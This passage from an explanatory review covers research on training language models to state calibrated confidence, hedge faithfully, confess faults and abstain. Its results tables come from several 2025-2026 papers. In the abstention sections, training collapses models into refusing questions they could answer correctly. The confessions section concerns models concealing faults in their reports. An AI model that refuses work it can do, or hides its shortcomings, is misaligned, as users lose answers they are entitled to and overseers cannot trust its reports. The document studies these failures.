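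| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the model still got about 38% of the questions wrong. Its confidence ratings became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with their AUROC rising from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.69. The reward therefore made the model's stated confidence better reflect the information it had, but did not prevent many errors.

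The improvement only partly carried over to the other subjects. The ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of the model trained for accuracy alone, but still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the accuracy-only model to analyse its uncertainty before rating an answer, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

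### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Accuracy and calibration can conflict when a model is trained for both together. Accuracy training makes successful responses more likely. If those responses also tend to be more confident, it raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that under these conditions the two goals push the model's parameters in opposing directions.

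They solve this by rewarding the answer and the confidence rating separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its rating. The accuracy reward applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward applies only to the rating tokens.

They also change the target for the rating. Whether one attempt succeeds is partly luck, so they combine it with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question:

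target = λ × share of attempts right + (1 − λ) × outcome of this attempt

For example, if five of eight attempts are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. The penalty is the absolute difference between the rating and the target. If the target were only the outcome, this penalty would encourage exaggeration. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.48 for stating 60%.

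Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and averaged its results over five sets of mathematics problems. In the table, the model states its confidence in every case.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Accuracy only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Combined reward of Damani and colleagues | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The accuracy-only model scored higher, at 60.4%, when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for a rating. Separate rewards therefore roughly preserved accuracy but did not clearly raise it. The combined reward reduced accuracy more on some difficult tests. On the programming test LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% with the combined reward, but only to 31.4% with separate rewards.

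A later replication suggests that the combined reward usually lowers accuracy little, if at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) retrained two other Qwen models with this reward and tested them on eight sets of questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's pooled accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after accuracy-only training. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.2% and 64.0%. The smaller model did worse on the AIME mathematics competition, scoring 16.3% compared with 20.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. The conflict seems real, though its practical effect depends on the model and the task.

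### Matching hedges to internal uncertainty

Most users see hedges, not ratings. Two methods try to make the strength of a model's wording match its internal confidence, again estimated from the agreement between repeated answers. Both methods use a measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |how certain the wording sounds − internal confidence|

Researchers measure how closely a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. They average this within bands of internal confidence, then across the bands, so that a model can't score well just by being confident most of the time. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1.

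In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt. They had GPT-4o and Claude write instructions that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of suitable hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness was 0.57 when the prompt simply asked it to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these instructions. Without the description of self-awareness, it still reached 0.68 or 0.69, so much of the gain came from the advice on hedging. The method improved faithfulness across ten sets of questions and left accuracy largely unchanged.

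People preferred the new responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the hedges helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains a model to match its stated confidence to how consistent its answers are. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, they calculated how many of the others were consistent with it and added a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 60% or "certain" for 95%. They then trained the model on its own answers with these phrases, without using the correct answers at any point in the procedure.

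The table compares OLMo 2 13B before and after the training. The training used only PopQA questions, so the other two sets test whether the hedging transfers.

| Question set | Faithfulness, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 → 0.78 | 23.6% → 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 → 0.76 | 44.7% → 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 → 0.77 | 66.1% → 65.7% |

The hedges became much more faithful on all three sets, but the model was wrong at least as often as before. On PopQA, it described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. The hedge gives readers reason to distrust the name, but they still don't know who directed the film.

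A model's hedges can also be faithful when it makes the same error consistently. If it wrongly gave 1899 as the Eiffel Tower's opening date in every attempt, "certainly 1899" would be perfectly faithful. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between faithfulness and ordinary calibration error, and that some methods designed to improve calibration made hedges less faithful. Better hedges can therefore convey a model's information more accurately, but they can't supply information it lacks.

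### Confessions after the answer

In OpenAI's work on confessions, published in December 2025, the model follows its answer with a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not lower the answer's score, so the model has less incentive to conceal one.

A confession can expose an error but can't prevent it, because the answer is already complete. Rewarding the confession separately encourages honest reporting but gives the model no reason to answer differently. Developers could hold back each answer or action until they have checked the confession, which would then work much like a verifier. Even then, a model can confess only to faults it can detect, so one that consistently produced 1899 might honestly report that it had done nothing wrong.

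### Training models to abstain

Abstention training directly trains a model's decision to answer or abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The next table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

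| Model | Right | Wrong | Share answered | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 37.7% |
| Trained for accuracy | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Trained to abstain | 31.0% | 20.5% | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Prompted only, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 91.8% | 41.1% |
| Trained for accuracy, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| Trained to abstain, with documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 63.2% | 70.3% |

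When the model had no documents to consult, abstention training cut wrong answers by more than half compared with prompting, and the model gave about one fewer right answer per hundred questions. But the model left almost half of the questions unanswered, and its share of right answers was 6 to 8 percentage points lower than with accuracy training.

On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the model that had learned to abstain answered only 24% of the questions without documents, and about two thirds of those answers were still wrong. Abstention training reduces errors, but it doesn't make the remaining answers reliable on every subject.

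*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports similar gains with a simpler score on short questions, which gives 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. On PopQA, the model correctly answered 40.2% of the questions it attempted, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. A model could get full marks by declining every question, but the training also penalises moving too far from the original model's behaviour.

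### When training silences a model

That kind of penalty does not always prevent a collapse into refusal. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how the collapse can happen. If most of the training questions are too hard, answering loses points on average, and training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. This also affects questions it could get right. The training signal that could reverse the change is proportional to:

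a × (1 − a)

where a is the probability of answering. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. The pull back towards the original model contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. This drop did not occur when they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions. A larger model recovered in a single run, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

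Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse, so their experiment doesn't show how common collapse is. However, *KARL* (2026) reports similar behaviour with the same scores that Wei and colleagues used. Abstention rose rapidly and accuracy fell.

Small changes in the scores can also greatly change the outcome. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Granite 3.3 2B almost never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when abstaining earned −0.5, and always abstained when it earned 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen3-4B answered 59% of the questions and got about 83% of those right. The same training failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

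Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training, rewarding both accuracy and calibrated confidence, and withholding low-confidence answers only when people use the model. They give accuracy more weight than Damani and colleagues did, because with equal weights the model has almost no incentive to improve an answer that is certain to be wrong. In their test, coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved, although they read confidence from the model's activations rather than its words.

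### Better answers or better choices

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it chooses better which answers to withhold, or because it answers better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two by comparing methods at the same share of questions answered:

errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − original errors withheld

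Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions wrong, and training teaches it to withhold 30 of those answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 26 errors among 70 answers, an error rate of 37%. If training also corrects five more of those 70 answers than it makes wrong, 21 errors remain and the rate falls to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with an external filter applied to the original model, across three models and three sets of factual questions. The filter withheld answers whose meaning varied most between repeated attempts. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those whose answers the filter withheld. TruthRL's advantage came from correcting errors, with a net gain of about 5 correct answers for every 100 given.

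The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. When this method and the standard version of TruthRL answered the same share of questions, 26.0% of its answers were wrong, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL. Without the accuracy training, 31.5% were wrong. The difference from TruthRL is small, and the comparison covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But it suggests that a model does not have to learn to abstain if developers can check its confidence separately. Developers can also adjust the probe's threshold later, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed the share of questions it answered.

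### Letting the user set the standard

He and colleagues trained models to adjust their threshold for answering. The user states a target p, such as 90% accuracy, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds p. During training, a wrong answer loses p ÷ (1 − p) points, so the penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%.

Earlier training of this kind had failed, and He and colleagues traced much of the failure to a routine step in a common training method. The method adjusts each attempt's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For one right and one wrong attempt, the scores are 1 and −1 at the lower target and 1 and −9 at the higher one. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as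 training went on, which kept the training stable.

Across eight sets of questions, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% lowered the share of questions that the resulting 4-billion-parameter model answered from about 81% to 51%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The models in RiskEval, by contrast, had barely reacted to higher penalties.

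On competition mathematics, low accuracy targets removed many wrong answers but barely changed the number of right ones. Obscure facts were much harder. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model got only 8% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 37 percentage points below the target on average. He and colleagues attribute such errors mostly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for choosing the questions it can answer.
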